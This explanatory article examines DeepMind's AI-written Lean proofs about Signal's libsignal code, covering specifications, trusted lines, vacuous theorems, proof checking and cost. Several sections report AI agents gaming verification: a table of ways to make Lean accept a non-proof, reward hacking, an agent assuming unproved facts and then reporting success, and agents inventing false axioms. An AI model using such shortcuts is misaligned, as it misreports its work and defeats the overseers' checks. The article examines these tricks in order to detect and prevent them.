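The agents that wrote the proofs ran on Gemini Carbon, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The researchers report in the paper that they didn't write any lines of proof by hand.

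AI agents that write Lean usually work by trial and error, because Lean reports exactly what is missing from an unfinished proof. The midpoint program, which adds two numbers and halves the sum, gives a small example. In the code below, `mid` is the result that the program computes, `Nat` means a natural number, and `%` gives the remainder after division:

```
def mid (a b : Nat) : Nat := ((a + b) % 2^64) / 2

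theorem mid_correct (a b : Nat) (ha : a < 2^63) (hb : b < 2^63) :
    mid a b = (a + b) / 2 := by
  unfold mid
  rw [Nat.mod_eq_of_lt]
```

Everything before `by` is the specification, and the last two lines are a first attempt at a proof. The first of them replaces `mid` with its definition. The second uses a theorem from Lean's library, which states that the remainder of *x* divided by *y* is simply *x* when *x* is smaller than *y*. Lean rejects the attempt because one claim is still unproved:

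```
a + b < 2^64
```

The agent can now complete the proof by adding a third line with the command `omega`, which automatically proves simple facts about whole numbers.

A proof covering 140,000 instructions is much too long to write this way in one piece, but an agent can break it into whatever smaller theorems it chooses. Nobody will be able to prove a false one, and a true but useless one will leave the main theorem unproved. People therefore don't have to review the smaller theorems, which is why 26,000 trusted lines are enough for a proof of 6.5 million lines.

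Smaller theorems also allow several agents to work at once. While one agent proves that a function computes the hash chain correctly, another can assume that result in a proof about decrypting messages. If the first agent fails, the second proof is incomplete, but its other steps are still valid. Chaudhuri and colleagues call their agents a team, though the abstract doesn't specify how many there were, how they divided the work or how often they failed.

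### Proving that a program is insecure

An agent may fail to prove a theorem because the theorem is false or because the agent isn't good enough. Failure alone doesn't show which. To show that a program is insecure, an agent has to prove the opposite of the security theorem:

```
Security:    in every run, the attacker does not learn the key
Insecurity:  there is a run in which the attacker learns the key
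```

The usual way to prove the second statement is to describe such a run step by step, which gives an attack that works in the model. DeepMind's researchers tested this with the two old bugs they restored in copies of libsignal. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered program was insecure.

That is better evidence than if the agents had merely failed to prove the altered programs secure. But the test included only two bugs, and the researchers already knew about both.

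### How much people helped

Chaudhuri and colleagues call the agents that wrote the proofs autonomous, in contrast to the agent that wrote specifications under human guidance. Antipov writes that specialists directed the agents. Both descriptions can be right, because a researcher could tell an agent which theorem to prove next, or suggest an approach in plain English, without writing any Lean. Nobody wrote any of the proofs by hand, but that doesn't show how much help the agents received.

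The agents referred about 1% of the work to people for review, but press accounts differ on whether this was 1% of the proof or of the codebase. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* says the proof, in which case the share would be about 65,000 lines. Schock (2026), on the German site SmartHome Kompass, says the codebase. The two accounts agree if "codebase" means the Lean code, but if it means libsignal, the share would be about 1,400 machine instructions.

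The purpose of this review is also unclear. The 26,000 trusted lines are only 0.4% of the proof, so a review of 65,000 lines would have to include other material. If that material was ordinary proof steps, reading it would have added little, because the kernel checks every step. Schock also reports that Signal employees gave feedback on the method.

### What the gatekeeper has to refuse

A Lean file can compile without errors and still not prove the theorem that people approved. An agent that couldn't prove the midpoint theorem could make any of these changes:

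| What the agent does | Why Lean accepts the file | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the condition `b < 2^63` to `b < 0` | No natural number is below 0, so the theorem covers no cases and is trivially true | Compare the statement with the approved one |
| Defines `mid a b` as `(a + b) / 2` | The theorem is now true by definition, but no longer describes the program | Compare every definition that the statement uses |
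| Adds the axiom that `(x + y) % 2^64 = x + y` for all *x* and *y* | Lean accepts axioms without proof | List the axioms that the proof uses |
| Writes `sorry` instead of the last step | `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and causes only a warning | List the axioms, because Lean records the placeholder as one |

The second change is easy to overlook because the theorem's text stays the same. The third does the most damage because an agent could use it to prove anything, including that libsignal is secure. If *x* is 2^64 and *y* is 0, the axiom gives 0 = 2^64, and any statement follows from a contradiction like this.

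Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, even indirectly, so reviewers don't have to search 6.5 million lines for a false one. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, which makes an extra one easy to spot. DeepMind's theorems also depend on unproved assumptions, such as the hardness of the Diffie-Hellman problem. These belong in the approved specification, where reviewers can see them.

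These checks are especially important when an AI agent writes the specifications and proofs. Developers often train such agents by rewarding them when they pass an automatic test. If the test only checked that the file compiles, changing 2^63 to 0 would earn the same reward as a real proof and take much less effort. Training would then make the shortcut more common, a problem known as reward hacking. Even without such training, an agent could leave a gap in a proof, for example by adding an axiom to get past a difficult step and never going back to prove it.

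The four changes in the table use ordinary features of Lean, so an agent could make them much more easily than it could exploit a kernel bug. Breitner hasn't seen agents exploit kernel bugs unprompted.

AlphaProof Code accepts a proof only if the kernel checks it against the approved specification, according to Chaudhuri and colleagues. A gatekeeper that enforces this rule properly must reject all four changes. The abstract doesn't list the individual checks.

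A Lean file can also get around a simple check by running its own program during compilation, which could record a theorem as proved without sending the proof to the kernel. Lean's developers recommend checking finished proofs again separately. De Moura describes a command, new in October 2026, that exports the finished work and checks it with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. The whole process runs in a sandbox, which limits what a malicious file can do to the computer. Lean's manual, the Lean Language Reference, also has a page on the subject, *Validating a Lean Proof*.

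### The same checks in mathematics

Mathematicians face the same problem with AI-written proofs. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, summarises four questions that Kevin Buzzard recommends asking about a proof in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the stated theorem?
4. Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

In AlphaProof Code, the human reviewers are responsible for the first question and the gatekeeper for the second and third. The usual way to address the fourth is to check the proof with several independent kernels.

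In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. A month later, Buzzard wrote on the Xena blog that nobody had yet tested this code systematically.

They did ask them about the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude, in about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres reports that the Lean community confirmed the next day that it proved the hypothesis. They could do this so quickly partly because the hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted the statement to suit their proof.

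DeepMind's researchers had no existing statement of libsignal's security to use, so they wrote their own with help from the same model that later wrote the proofs. If the specification is fixed before the agents start work, they can't weaken it later, but it is still less independent than one that other people wrote for other purposes.

### From AlphaProof to AlphaProof Code

The first AlphaProof, from 2024, was designed for mathematics problems. Google DeepMind (2024) explained that people had written too little formal mathematics to train a model on. The researchers therefore trained a Gemini model to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean, which gave them a large library of formal problems.

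AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching through possible proof steps. Whenever it found a proof that Lean accepted, the researchers used that proof to train it further, so it could go on to harder problems. DeepMind published the method in *Nature* in 2025, after AlphaProof's success at the 2024 olympiad. People had translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof didn't have to write its own specifications.

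AlphaProof Nexus followed in May 2026 and solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aarhus University classes it as a formal system for research mathematics, which writes proofs that a computer can check, whereas informal systems write arguments that human experts have to read. The strongest systems of both kinds are usually agents built around a general-purpose language model.

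For Nexus that model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The model wrote proof steps in Lean and used the error messages in its next attempt, much as in the midpoint example. DeepMind built four versions of the agent, from simple to complex. Computing cost a few hundred dollars per problem. People checked the results only at the end.

AlphaProof Code also combines Gemini with Lean and accepts only proofs that Lean has checked. It is new in helping to write the specifications and in applying the method to machine code. A single failure also matters more for libsignal than it did for Nexus. Nexus could count as a success for solving nine Erdős problems even though it failed on 344 others. If the agents had failed to prove one necessary fact about one libsignal function, every security theorem that depended on that fact would have remained unproved. But most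 facts about individual functions are probably far easier to prove than an open problem in mathematics.

Ganglani writes that AlphaProof Code uses the "same proof-search machinery" as the original AlphaProof, but gives no source for this. Ganglani also implies that AlphaProof worked on olympiad geometry, which a separate system handled, so the post isn't a reliable guide to how AlphaProof Code is related to AlphaProof. The paper's abstract describes a team of agents, but doesn't mention AlphaProof's search method or whether the agents learned from each finished proof, as AlphaProof did.

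Antipov notes that DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the experiment cost or announced a commercial version of AlphaProof Code. Other researchers can check the published proof without knowing how the agents found it, but they would need to know much more to repeat the work on another program.

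## Whether the specifications say the right thing

AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper accepts only proofs of the theorems that people approved, but it can't check whether those theorems describe security as Signal's users would understand it. If the researchers had left an ability out of their definition of the attacker, Lean would still have accepted the proof, and an attack using that ability might still work against Signal.

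### What a reader has to trust

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for a theorem to mean what people take it to mean. In the Signal proof, this includes about 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions and about 8,000 lines on ARM machine code. *Signal 協定一對一對話的機器檢查證明與美國大陪審團傳票* (2026), the Chinese edition of the anoni.net community's article, takes both figures from the paper's own count. The theorems also depend on things outside those lines:

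| What has to be right | What could be wrong | How someone could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Security specifications and definitions | They describe a weaker property or a weaker attacker than intended | Read them |
| Machine-code semantics | A real ARM chip does something different | Compare the definitions with ARM's manual and with a real chip |
| Code of the cryptographic primitives | A function doesn't return what its specification requires | Verify or test that code |
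| Lean's kernel | It accepts an invalid proof | Check the proof with other kernels |
| The compiler, runtime and computer behind the kernel | They run a correct kernel incorrectly | Use a kernel built with a different compiler |

The AI agents, the Rust compiler and the 6.5 million lines of proof don't appear in the table. A mistake in any of the proof's steps would make the kernel reject it. A definition is different, because Lean has nothing to compare it with. Someone could write this:

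```
def Secret (key : ByteArray) : Prop := key.size ≥ 16
```

If a specification defined a secret key as any key of 16 bytes or more, Lean would treat even a published key of that length as secret. Only a person who knows what "secret" should mean can recognize that the definition is wrong.

A proof about Rust source code would have required readers to trust different things. The Beneficial AI Foundation has a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic, in Lean. Its list of what a reader must trust begins with Lean's proof checker and Aeneas, the tool that translates the Rust code. Instead of Aeneas, DeepMind's researchers rely on their definitions of ARM instructions.

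In a blog post passage that Schneier quotes, DeepMind says people could limit their second look to the 1% that the agents highlighted "because Lean automatically checks the rest". This is misleading because Lean checks the highlighted steps too, and it can't check whether any of the definitions are right. An agent that has misunderstood a definition may fail to highlight it, so the experts' review of every specification is a more important safeguard than the second look.

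### True theorems that guarantee nothing

A theorem with an assumption that can never hold is true whatever its conclusion is. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. Suppose someone wants to state that a thief can't read old messages whose keys Bob's phone has deleted, and writes:

```
theorem old_messages_stay_secret (run : Run) (n : Nat)
    (h1 : run.decrypted n < run.theft)
    (h2 : run.deleted n < run.decrypted n) :
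    ¬ run.attackerKnows (run.messageKey n)
```

Here `run.decrypted n` is the time when Bob's phone decrypted message *n*, `run.deleted n` is the time when it deleted that message's key, and `¬` means "not". The second assumption requires the phone to have deleted the key before using it to decrypt the message, which is impossible. It should have required the phone to have deleted the key before the theft. As written, the theorem covers no runs, so it would be true even of a program that sent every key to the attacker. An agent could prove it in a few lines by showing that the assumption is impossible, and a proof that short would be easy to miss among 6.5 million lines.

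A theorem can also be about the wrong thing. Suppose a program computes the encryption key correctly but then, because of a bug, encrypts with 32 zero bytes:

```
key = KDF(Double Ratchet message key, SPQR message key)
send encrypt(text, zeros)
```

The attacker can't learn `key`, since the program never uses it, but anyone can read the messages. Bob's phone has the same bug and decrypts with zeros too, so the users notice nothing. A theorem about the secrecy of the text would be false for this program, so nobody could prove it. EconoTimes lists the confidentiality of messages among DeepMind's computational results, and a properly stated theorem of that kind would exclude this bug, while one about handshake secrecy alone would not.

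Contradictory assumptions are harder to spot, because each may look reasonable by itself. Someone might assume that a hash function never gives the same result for two different inputs. This causes no contradiction in the symbolic model, where hash(x) and hash(y) are different terms. But a real hash function with a 32-byte output has only 2^256 possible results and far more possible inputs, so some inputs must share a result. If the Lean code also defined the output as 32 bytes, the assumption would contradict that definition, and an agent could use the contradiction to prove anything.

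Computational proofs avoid this by assuming only that no efficient attacker can find two such inputs. DeepMind's symbolic theorems need more care because they are about a compiled program and must connect symbolic terms to bytes.

### When a successful proof is evidence for the definitions

Mathematicians have the same difficulty with long definitions. On the Xena blog, Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that takes up more than 10,000 lines on top of Lean's main library of mathematics. In another example, the company Axiom's AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions its statement depends on are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. Some of these define the sporadic groups, which fit none of the list's regular families. Buzzard hasn't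 met anyone who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and he considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

That reasoning works well for a classification. If a mistake in a definition replaced one of the sporadic groups with another group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it.

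It works less well for Signal. The agents' success is good evidence against mistakes in the specifications that give the attacker too much power, such as the ability to decrypt without a key, because those would make the security theorems false and the agents would have failed to prove them. It isn't evidence against mistakes that give the attacker too little power, which make the theorems easier to prove. For example, if the definition didn't let the attacker resend an old message, every proof would still succeed.

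A statement can also be correct but weaker than people assume. OpenAI's October release of mathematics papers included Lean code for 290 theorems. Buzzard reports that in about 38 of these cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

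### Two old bugs put back

DeepMind's researchers tested whether the specifications were strict enough by checking them against programs known to be insecure. They put two long-fixed bugs, the unsafe session state and the broken public-key check, back into an isolated copy of libsignal. The agents proved that each altered program violated a symbolic theorem.

WIRED, in a passage that Schneier quotes, reports that the researchers ran AlphaProof Code on older versions of Signal and that it "correctly identified" the flaws. Antipov, EconoTimes and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* report instead that the researchers restored the bugs. Restoring them makes a better experiment, because an old version of libsignal differs from the current one in many ways, any of which might make a theorem false. If a copy differs only by one restored bug, there is little doubt about what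 made the theorem false.

The word "identified" may also be too strong. Proving that a known bug breaks a theorem is easier than discovering the bug. None of these accounts specifies whether the researchers told the agents what they had changed.

The test does show that the two theorems aren't vacuous. To prove that a program violates a theorem, an agent has to find a run in which all the theorem's assumptions hold and its conclusion is false. The theorem about keys deleted before use has no such run, because its assumptions never hold. The agents found such a run in each altered program, so the two theorems' assumptions can hold, and their conclusions are strong enough to exclude at least these bugs.

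However, the test can't rule out contradictory assumptions. If the Lean code contained a contradiction, the agents could have used it to prove the altered programs insecure and the real one secure. Reviewers have to check for contradictions separately, starting with the list of axioms Lean can produce for each theorem.

Both bugs violated symbolic theorems, so the test gives no direct evidence about the computational theorems. These include the results on forward secrecy and post-compromise security, where the definition of a fresh key is easy to get wrong. A similar test for the computational theorems would restore a bug that leaks part of a key or leaves an old key in the session. The agents would then have to describe an attacker and prove that its advantage is large.

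Two bugs are also a very small sample. Specifications that could detect only half of all serious bugs would still detect both of two randomly chosen ones a quarter of the time. To be 95% confident that the specifications detect at least nine in ten, DeepMind would have to restore 29 randomly chosen bugs and detect them all, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. The two bugs weren't chosen at random either. People had already found and understood them, and a specification is most likely to cover the kinds of mistake that its authors know about.

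An incomplete specification can help find bugs, but it can't show that there are none. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 describe some of the company's software in Lean. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, accept that the bugs were real but argue that such a run doesn't yet show that the code is correct. A programmer can confirm each reported bug by looking at the code, but bugs that the specification doesn't cover go unreported.

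### Fifteen faults in an earlier analysis

Antipov reported that DeepMind's team found 15 gaps and errors in an earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet, but doesn't name the analysis, describe the faults or mention a reply from its authors. Cryptographers have published several such analyses, so it would be unfair to assume that Antipov means any particular one.

The number of faults indicates little about how serious they are. A fault may be a gap, where a proof written for human readers skips a step that turns out to need an argument. Often someone can supply the argument and the theorem stands. Other faults change the result. If a proof doesn't account for the attacker's ability to choose which session to attack, the correct bound on the attacker's advantage could be much larger than the published one. In the worst case, the theorem is false and the protocol has an overlooked weakness.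 Antipov's statement that the faults weren't in Signal's code makes this less likely, but doesn't establish how much of the analysis still holds.

Lean is good at finding faults in reasoning because it rejects any step that doesn't follow. But if a definition of freshness copied from a published analysis excluded too many keys, Lean wouldn't reject it.

### Defects that survived a proof in Ada

Defects in other verified software show what kinds of mistake a proof can miss. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) used AI agents to write nearly all of 77,700 lines of security software in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for verification. SPARK's proof tool split the task into 49,280 facts and proved them all, but the software still had defects.

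One mistake was in FrodoKEM, a post-quantum key encapsulation mechanism that comes in several sizes. The agent's code packed two bits of the message into each number, which is right for the smallest size but wrong for the larger ones. The proof tool had shown only that the code was free of run-time errors, such as numbers too large for their storage, and packing the wrong number of bits doesn't cause such errors. The code passed the official tests for the smallest size, but the tests for the larger sizes revealed the mistake.

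Another was in SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The standard derives each session key by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them:

```
Standard:  HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
Agent:     HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

Again every proof succeeded. The handshake with OpenSSH, a widely used SSH program, also seemed to work, because a handshake doesn't use these keys. But the first encrypted packet failed to decrypt. If the agent's program had been running at both ends, both ends would have derived the same wrong keys and nobody would have noticed.

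Most Signal users are in that position, because the person they write to also uses libsignal. If libsignal joined the inputs to SK in the wrong order, the two phones would still agree on SK. An attacker would still lack the secret inputs, so a theorem about secrecy could be true despite the mistake. Only a specification that fixed the order and had been checked against Signal's published documents would reveal it.

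Philipp's agents also tried to avoid difficult proofs. In the first version of ML-KEM, an agent couldn't prove some facts, so it instructed the tool to assume them and reported success. A person noticed, and Philipp added a rule against this to the agent's instructions. The agent then began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. Philipp couldn't ban every exemption, because some code, such as code that handles network connections, must be exempt.

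The code of the cryptographic primitives is similarly exempt in DeepMind's project. If an agent could add a difficult function to the exempt list, the agent's proof would become much easier and the trusted computing base would grow. The gatekeeper should prevent this as long as the list is part of the approved specification. Someone who reads the 26,000 lines should still check that the list contains only cryptographic functions and that those functions behave as assumed.

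The comparison with Philipp's study is limited because DeepMind's theorems require far more of the code, and experts reviewed every specification. For every protocol and post-quantum scheme, Philipp's tool proved only that the code was free of run-time errors, and an agent had usually written both the code and the specification. But the checks that caught Philipp's two defects came from people who hadn't seen the agent's work, an advantage that a review of AI-written specifications may lack. Philipp warns that when one agent writes both a program and its tests, it can make the same wrong assumption in both, so the tests won't catch it. Among other remedies, Philipp suggests that standards bodies publish machine-readable specifications, so that an agent doesn't have to interpret prose.

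### Bugs in the software behind the proof

Two bugs in lean-zip, a compression library written and verified in Lean, were in code that its proofs didn't cover. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* traces the first to the part that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. This code read a file's size from the archive and reserved that much memory without checking whether the size was plausible, so a malicious archive could crash the program. The second was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs.

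According to an extract on jmason.ie (2026), Claude and AFL, a tool that runs a program on huge numbers of altered inputs, had great difficulty finding any errors and found none in the verified parts. The kirancodes.me post compares this with a 2011 study of C compilers, which found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert but none in the verified parts. By the same pattern, remaining flaws in libsignal are more likely to be in the code for groups or sealed sender than in the code that DeepMind's theorems cover.

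Signal's library, libsignal, isn't a Lean program, so the bug in Lean's runtime wouldn't affect phones that use it. But Lean's official kernel relies on the runtime when checking proofs, and a memory error could in principle make the kernel accept an invalid one. De Moura describes a version of the kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, instead of continuing and perhaps giving a wrong answer.

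The kernels also have bugs, and AI has made these easier to find. Breitner recalls a short spike of them in 2026 across Lean's kernel, the independent checkers and other proof assistants. Three weeks after publishing the postmortem on the bug behind the false Collatz disproof, de Moura published another about a wider search for such bugs.

Breitner concluded that the real remedy was a checker with its own proof, which led to the kernel con-leche. Claude wrote it and proved that it can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory contains none. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a mistake through. To guard against bugs in Lean's compiler and runtime, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into con-ron, a Rust version that uses neither, then used Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking method. De Moura considers it very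 unlikely that the Rust compiler has the same bug as Lean's. Anyone with a large enough computer can run both checkers on DeepMind's proof, though both would also accept the theorem about keys deleted before use.

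## Four weeks of work compared with earlier verification efforts

According to 日本時事新聞's report on its announcement, DeepMind finished in four weeks what usually takes teams of experts years. Nobody can check that comparison directly. If Chaudhuri and colleagues are right that their proofs are the first of their kind, no team has done the same job without AI and recorded how long it took. Other verification projects have published how much effort they took, but they proved different things.

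### What the four weeks include

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* describes both the specifications and the proofs, then says the whole project took four weeks. 日本時事新聞 says only that the verification took four weeks, which could exclude earlier preparation. The researchers may have built the AlphaProof Code framework and written definitions of ARM instructions beforehand, since neither is specific to Signal. The four weeks don't include training Gemini or developing Lean. The project also built partly on earlier verification of Signal done without AI.

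The paper has nine authors. If five of them had worked full time for the four weeks, the project would have taken 20 person-weeks. With all nine, it would have taken 36, or about eight months of work for one person.

### What other projects proved, and how long they took

| Program | What the proof establishes | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|
| Test program linked with libsignal | Its keys and messages are secure if the cryptographic primitives are sound | Four weeks |
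| seL4, an operating system kernel | The C code does what its specification requires | 20 person-years |
| curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic | Its functions return the right results | Three people for five months |
| The same library, verified again by the AI system CryptoProver | The same, starting from specifications that people had written | 11.4 hours and $466.99 |
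| SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library | The Rust code follows published standards and never stops with an error | For each new algorithm, about a week for an AI agent and a few days of human review |
| Borrow checker of Move, a programming language | Properties of the rules by which the checker accepts or rejects programs | 27 working days |

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives the figure for seL4. An operating system's kernel is its innermost part, which controls what other programs can do, and is unrelated to Lean's kernel. Twenty person-years is about 1,000 person-weeks, or roughly 30 to 50 times the effort on Signal. However, seL4's developers reported in 2009 that about nine of those years had gone into reusable tools and libraries. Excluding them lowers the ratio to between 16 and 29. DeepMind's researchers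 started with a mature proof assistant and could leave out the code of the cryptographic primitives, while the seL4 team had to verify nearly all of its kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

The two proofs of curve25519-dalek look like the fairest comparison, because they cover the same code. According to *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, people gave CryptoProver the preconditions and postconditions of the library's public functions, along with a trusted collection of definitions, arithmetic facts and axioms. CryptoProver, running on Claude Fable 5, wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs. Verus, a tool for verifying Rust code, then ran 2,031 checks and found no errors. The first team started without those specifications and definitions, so CryptoProver's 11.4 hours replace only part of the team's 15 person-months of work.

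They also exclude earlier failed attempts. An early version of the system worked on the library for 52.2 hours, at a cost of $1,452, and the agent reported that it had proved 97.1% of what was required. A manual audit found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of which were false for some inputs. Five other proofs had broken something elsewhere in the library. The instructions had forbidden both kinds of cheating, but no automatic check enforced them. The agent never broke the one rule that was checked automatically, which was against changing the specification. The researchers then added checks for the other rules. A fair comparison depends on whether each figure includes this sort of trial and error, and it isn't clear whether DeepMind's four weeks include it.

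Signal uses curve25519-dalek, so these proofs cover some of the code that DeepMind's theorems assume to be correct. But the results can't be directly combined into one theorem, because the Verus proofs are about Rust source code and DeepMind's are about machine instructions. Combining them would still require trusting the compiler or verifying its output for those functions.

Microsoft's researchers also verify Rust source code. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) report 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, about 14 to one. At first they needed about six months to verify a single layer of ML-KEM, the number-theoretic transform, which speeds up polynomial multiplication. By September 2026 an agent could write the specification, code and proof for a whole new algorithm in about a week. The researchers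 don't calculate a speed-up, because their tools and the agents both changed so much over that time. An agent that also writes the code can choose a form that is easy to verify, whereas DeepMind's agents had to work with libsignal as Signal's programmers had written it.

The figures for Move come from slides by the Lean project. Move's borrow checker rejects programs that might misuse references to stored data, and the proof took 27 working days with AI. According to the slides, the same work would take five to six months without AI, which would make AI four to five times faster. The other comparisons suggest a much larger gain, but this one may be more realistic because it covers one task from start to finish. However, the five to six months is an estimate, since nobody did the work without AI.

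### Why lines of proof measure so little

On average, DeepMind's agents produced about 232,000 lines of finished proof a day, nearly as many as Microsoft's whole SymCrypt development contains. However, the number of lines is a poor measure of how much was verified.

The number of lines depends heavily on how much the proof tools do automatically. Ho and colleagues give the example of a short function from ML-KEM that finds the remainder when a number is divided by 3,329. To save time, it avoids division and uses two multiplications, a shift and a subtraction. The proof that it returns the right remainder has two lines:

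```
unfold reduce
step* <;> scalar_tac
```

After `unfold` inserts the function's definition, `step*` goes through the operations one by one and leaves three facts to prove: the second multiplication doesn't produce too large a number, the subtraction doesn't go below zero, and the result is the correct remainder. Then `scalar_tac` proves all three. Without these commands, a proof of the same theorem could take dozens of lines, and an agent has little reason to look for the short version if Lean accepts the long one.

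The level of the code also affects the length of the proof. Aeneas uses Rust's rules to remove most questions about memory before a Lean proof begins, whereas DeepMind's agents had to resolve them by reasoning about addresses. That adds lines to the proof without adding a security property that users would notice.

A longer proof does not give more assurance either. In *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, Smith (2026) reports a total 28 times the length of the Signal proof for Anthropic's work with the company Theorem on 123 other libraries. The length does not show which properties those proofs cover.

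DeepMind's work has 6.5 million lines of proof and 26,000 trusted lines, a ratio of 250 to 1. This ratio is a poor measure of how much a reader gains from checking each trusted line, because the researchers could have raised it by writing a longer proof of the same results, or by deleting the specification of forward secrecy and proving less.

### The cost of computing

Comparing projects only by people's time favours those in which machines do most of the work. DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the Signal experiment cost, as Antipov noted, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was cheaper than employing experts or only faster.

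The Signal proof may or may not have saved money, depending on how much computing it used. If an expert costs $250,000 a year, the 20 person-years spent on seL4 would cost $5 million. If DeepMind's agents used $50,000 worth of computing, the computing cost less than three months of one expert's pay. If they used $5 million worth, they saved years but no money. CryptoProver's actual bill was $467, but its task was smaller and much of the preparation was already done, so that figure isn't a guide to what the Signal proof cost.

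Google told WIRED that the approach is computationally demanding, and Chaudhuri said there is "a long distance to go" before it can scale to all the world's software, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. The Signal proof covers 560 kilobytes of machine code, while a large web browser can have more than 100 megabytes. At the same rate of about 46 lines per instruction, a proof about 100 megabytes of code would have nearly 1.2 billion lines, all of which Lean would have to check.

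More computing power wouldn't be enough, because someone also has to decide what such a proof should establish. Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main constraint becomes writing specifications and choosing assumptions. Signal was a favourable case because its designers had published detailed documents about the protocol, and cryptographers had spent years defining forward secrecy and post-compromise security. There is no comparable definition of security for web browsers.

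### Keeping the proof up to date

Each new version of libsignal needs a new or repaired proof. If the proof consists of theorems about individual functions, how much someone has to redo depends on the change:

| Change | What needs a new or repaired proof |
|---|---|
| A newer compiler, with the same Rust code | Every function whose instructions or addresses changed |
| A faster version of one function | That function, but not the code that calls it if the precondition and postcondition stay the same |
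| A new way of storing sessions in memory | Every function that reads or writes a session |
| A new step in the protocol | The affected functions and the security theorems, after people have approved new specifications |
| A different type of processor | Every function, using new definitions of the instructions |

Even a harmless change can make a theorem false. The midpoint program adds two numbers in register x0, then halves the sum. A newer compiler might put the sum in x8 first:

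```
add x8, x0, x1      x8 := (x0 + x1) mod 2^64
lsr x0, x8, #1      x0 := x8 / 2, rounded down
ret
```

The program still returns the right answer. But the old theorem also stated that nothing else in the processor's state would change, and x8 now changes. An agent would have to revise the theorem to allow this, then check that no other proof relied on x8 staying the same. People wouldn't need to approve this smaller theorem. A separate project called Signal Shot aims to produce a proof about the Rust code. That proof wouldn't need this repair, but it would depend on the new compiler being correct.

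Extending the seL4 proofs to another processor can take years. Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, finished proving in 2024 that the kernel's code is correct on AArch64. It proved in 2025 that programs can't change data without permission, and in August 2026 that they can't learn information without permission. In June 2026, 17 years after the developers announced the first seL4 proof, it also finished verifying another version of the kernel for RISC-V processors, after years of work.

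Signal's code changes quickly. Between April and November 2026, libsignal went from version 0.88 to 0.105, which suggests a new minor version about every two weeks. If each one needed another four weeks of proof work, the verified version would always be out of date. Most changes probably affect only a small part of the proof, but nobody has published a test of this on libsignal. The paper's abstract doesn't cover maintaining the proof, and WIRED, as quoted by Schneier, calls the work "a sort of proof-of-concept project".

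AI should help more with maintaining proofs than with almost anything else in verification, because most repairs are tedious and Lean can check them all. Ho and colleagues report that agents relieve them of much of the work of keeping their proofs up to date, even though SymCrypt's code and the tools change often. Agents could also replace a function's old proof with a new one, as CryptoProver did for a whole library. DeepMind hasn't published the figures needed to tell whether a new proof for each Signal release would cost hundreds of dollars or millions.

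## Earlier verification of Signal and DeepMind's claim to be first

DeepMind's researchers have made two claims to be first. In the abstract of their paper, Chaudhuri and colleagues say nobody had previously proved a cryptographic protocol's security guarantees for the "unmodified code" of a widely used implementation. The claim on DeepMind's blog is broader. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*, Kohli and Chaudhuri write there that nobody had yet formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like Signal, with or without AI.

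If the words "like Signal" in the claim refer to messaging protocols, the claim concerns only a handful of programs. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* omits those words, so its version of the claim covers every widely deployed cryptographic protocol, including TLS, which protects web traffic, and WireGuard, which many virtual private networks use. Researchers had been verifying implementations of both for years.

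"Formally verified" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a program proved never to crash or one proved to keep its keys secret from an attacker. Only the paper's claim specifies that the proofs are about security.

### Proofs about the design

In 2016 Katriel Cohn-Gordon and four other cryptographers published *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*. Signal had released little documentation, so they worked out the protocol from its source code. They defined which key thefts would expose each message key, then proved in the computational model that it otherwise stays secret. They found no major flaws. They wrote the proof by hand, which makes mistakes easy to miss. DeepMind's team later reported 15 gaps and errors in one earlier analysis of the Double Ratchet.

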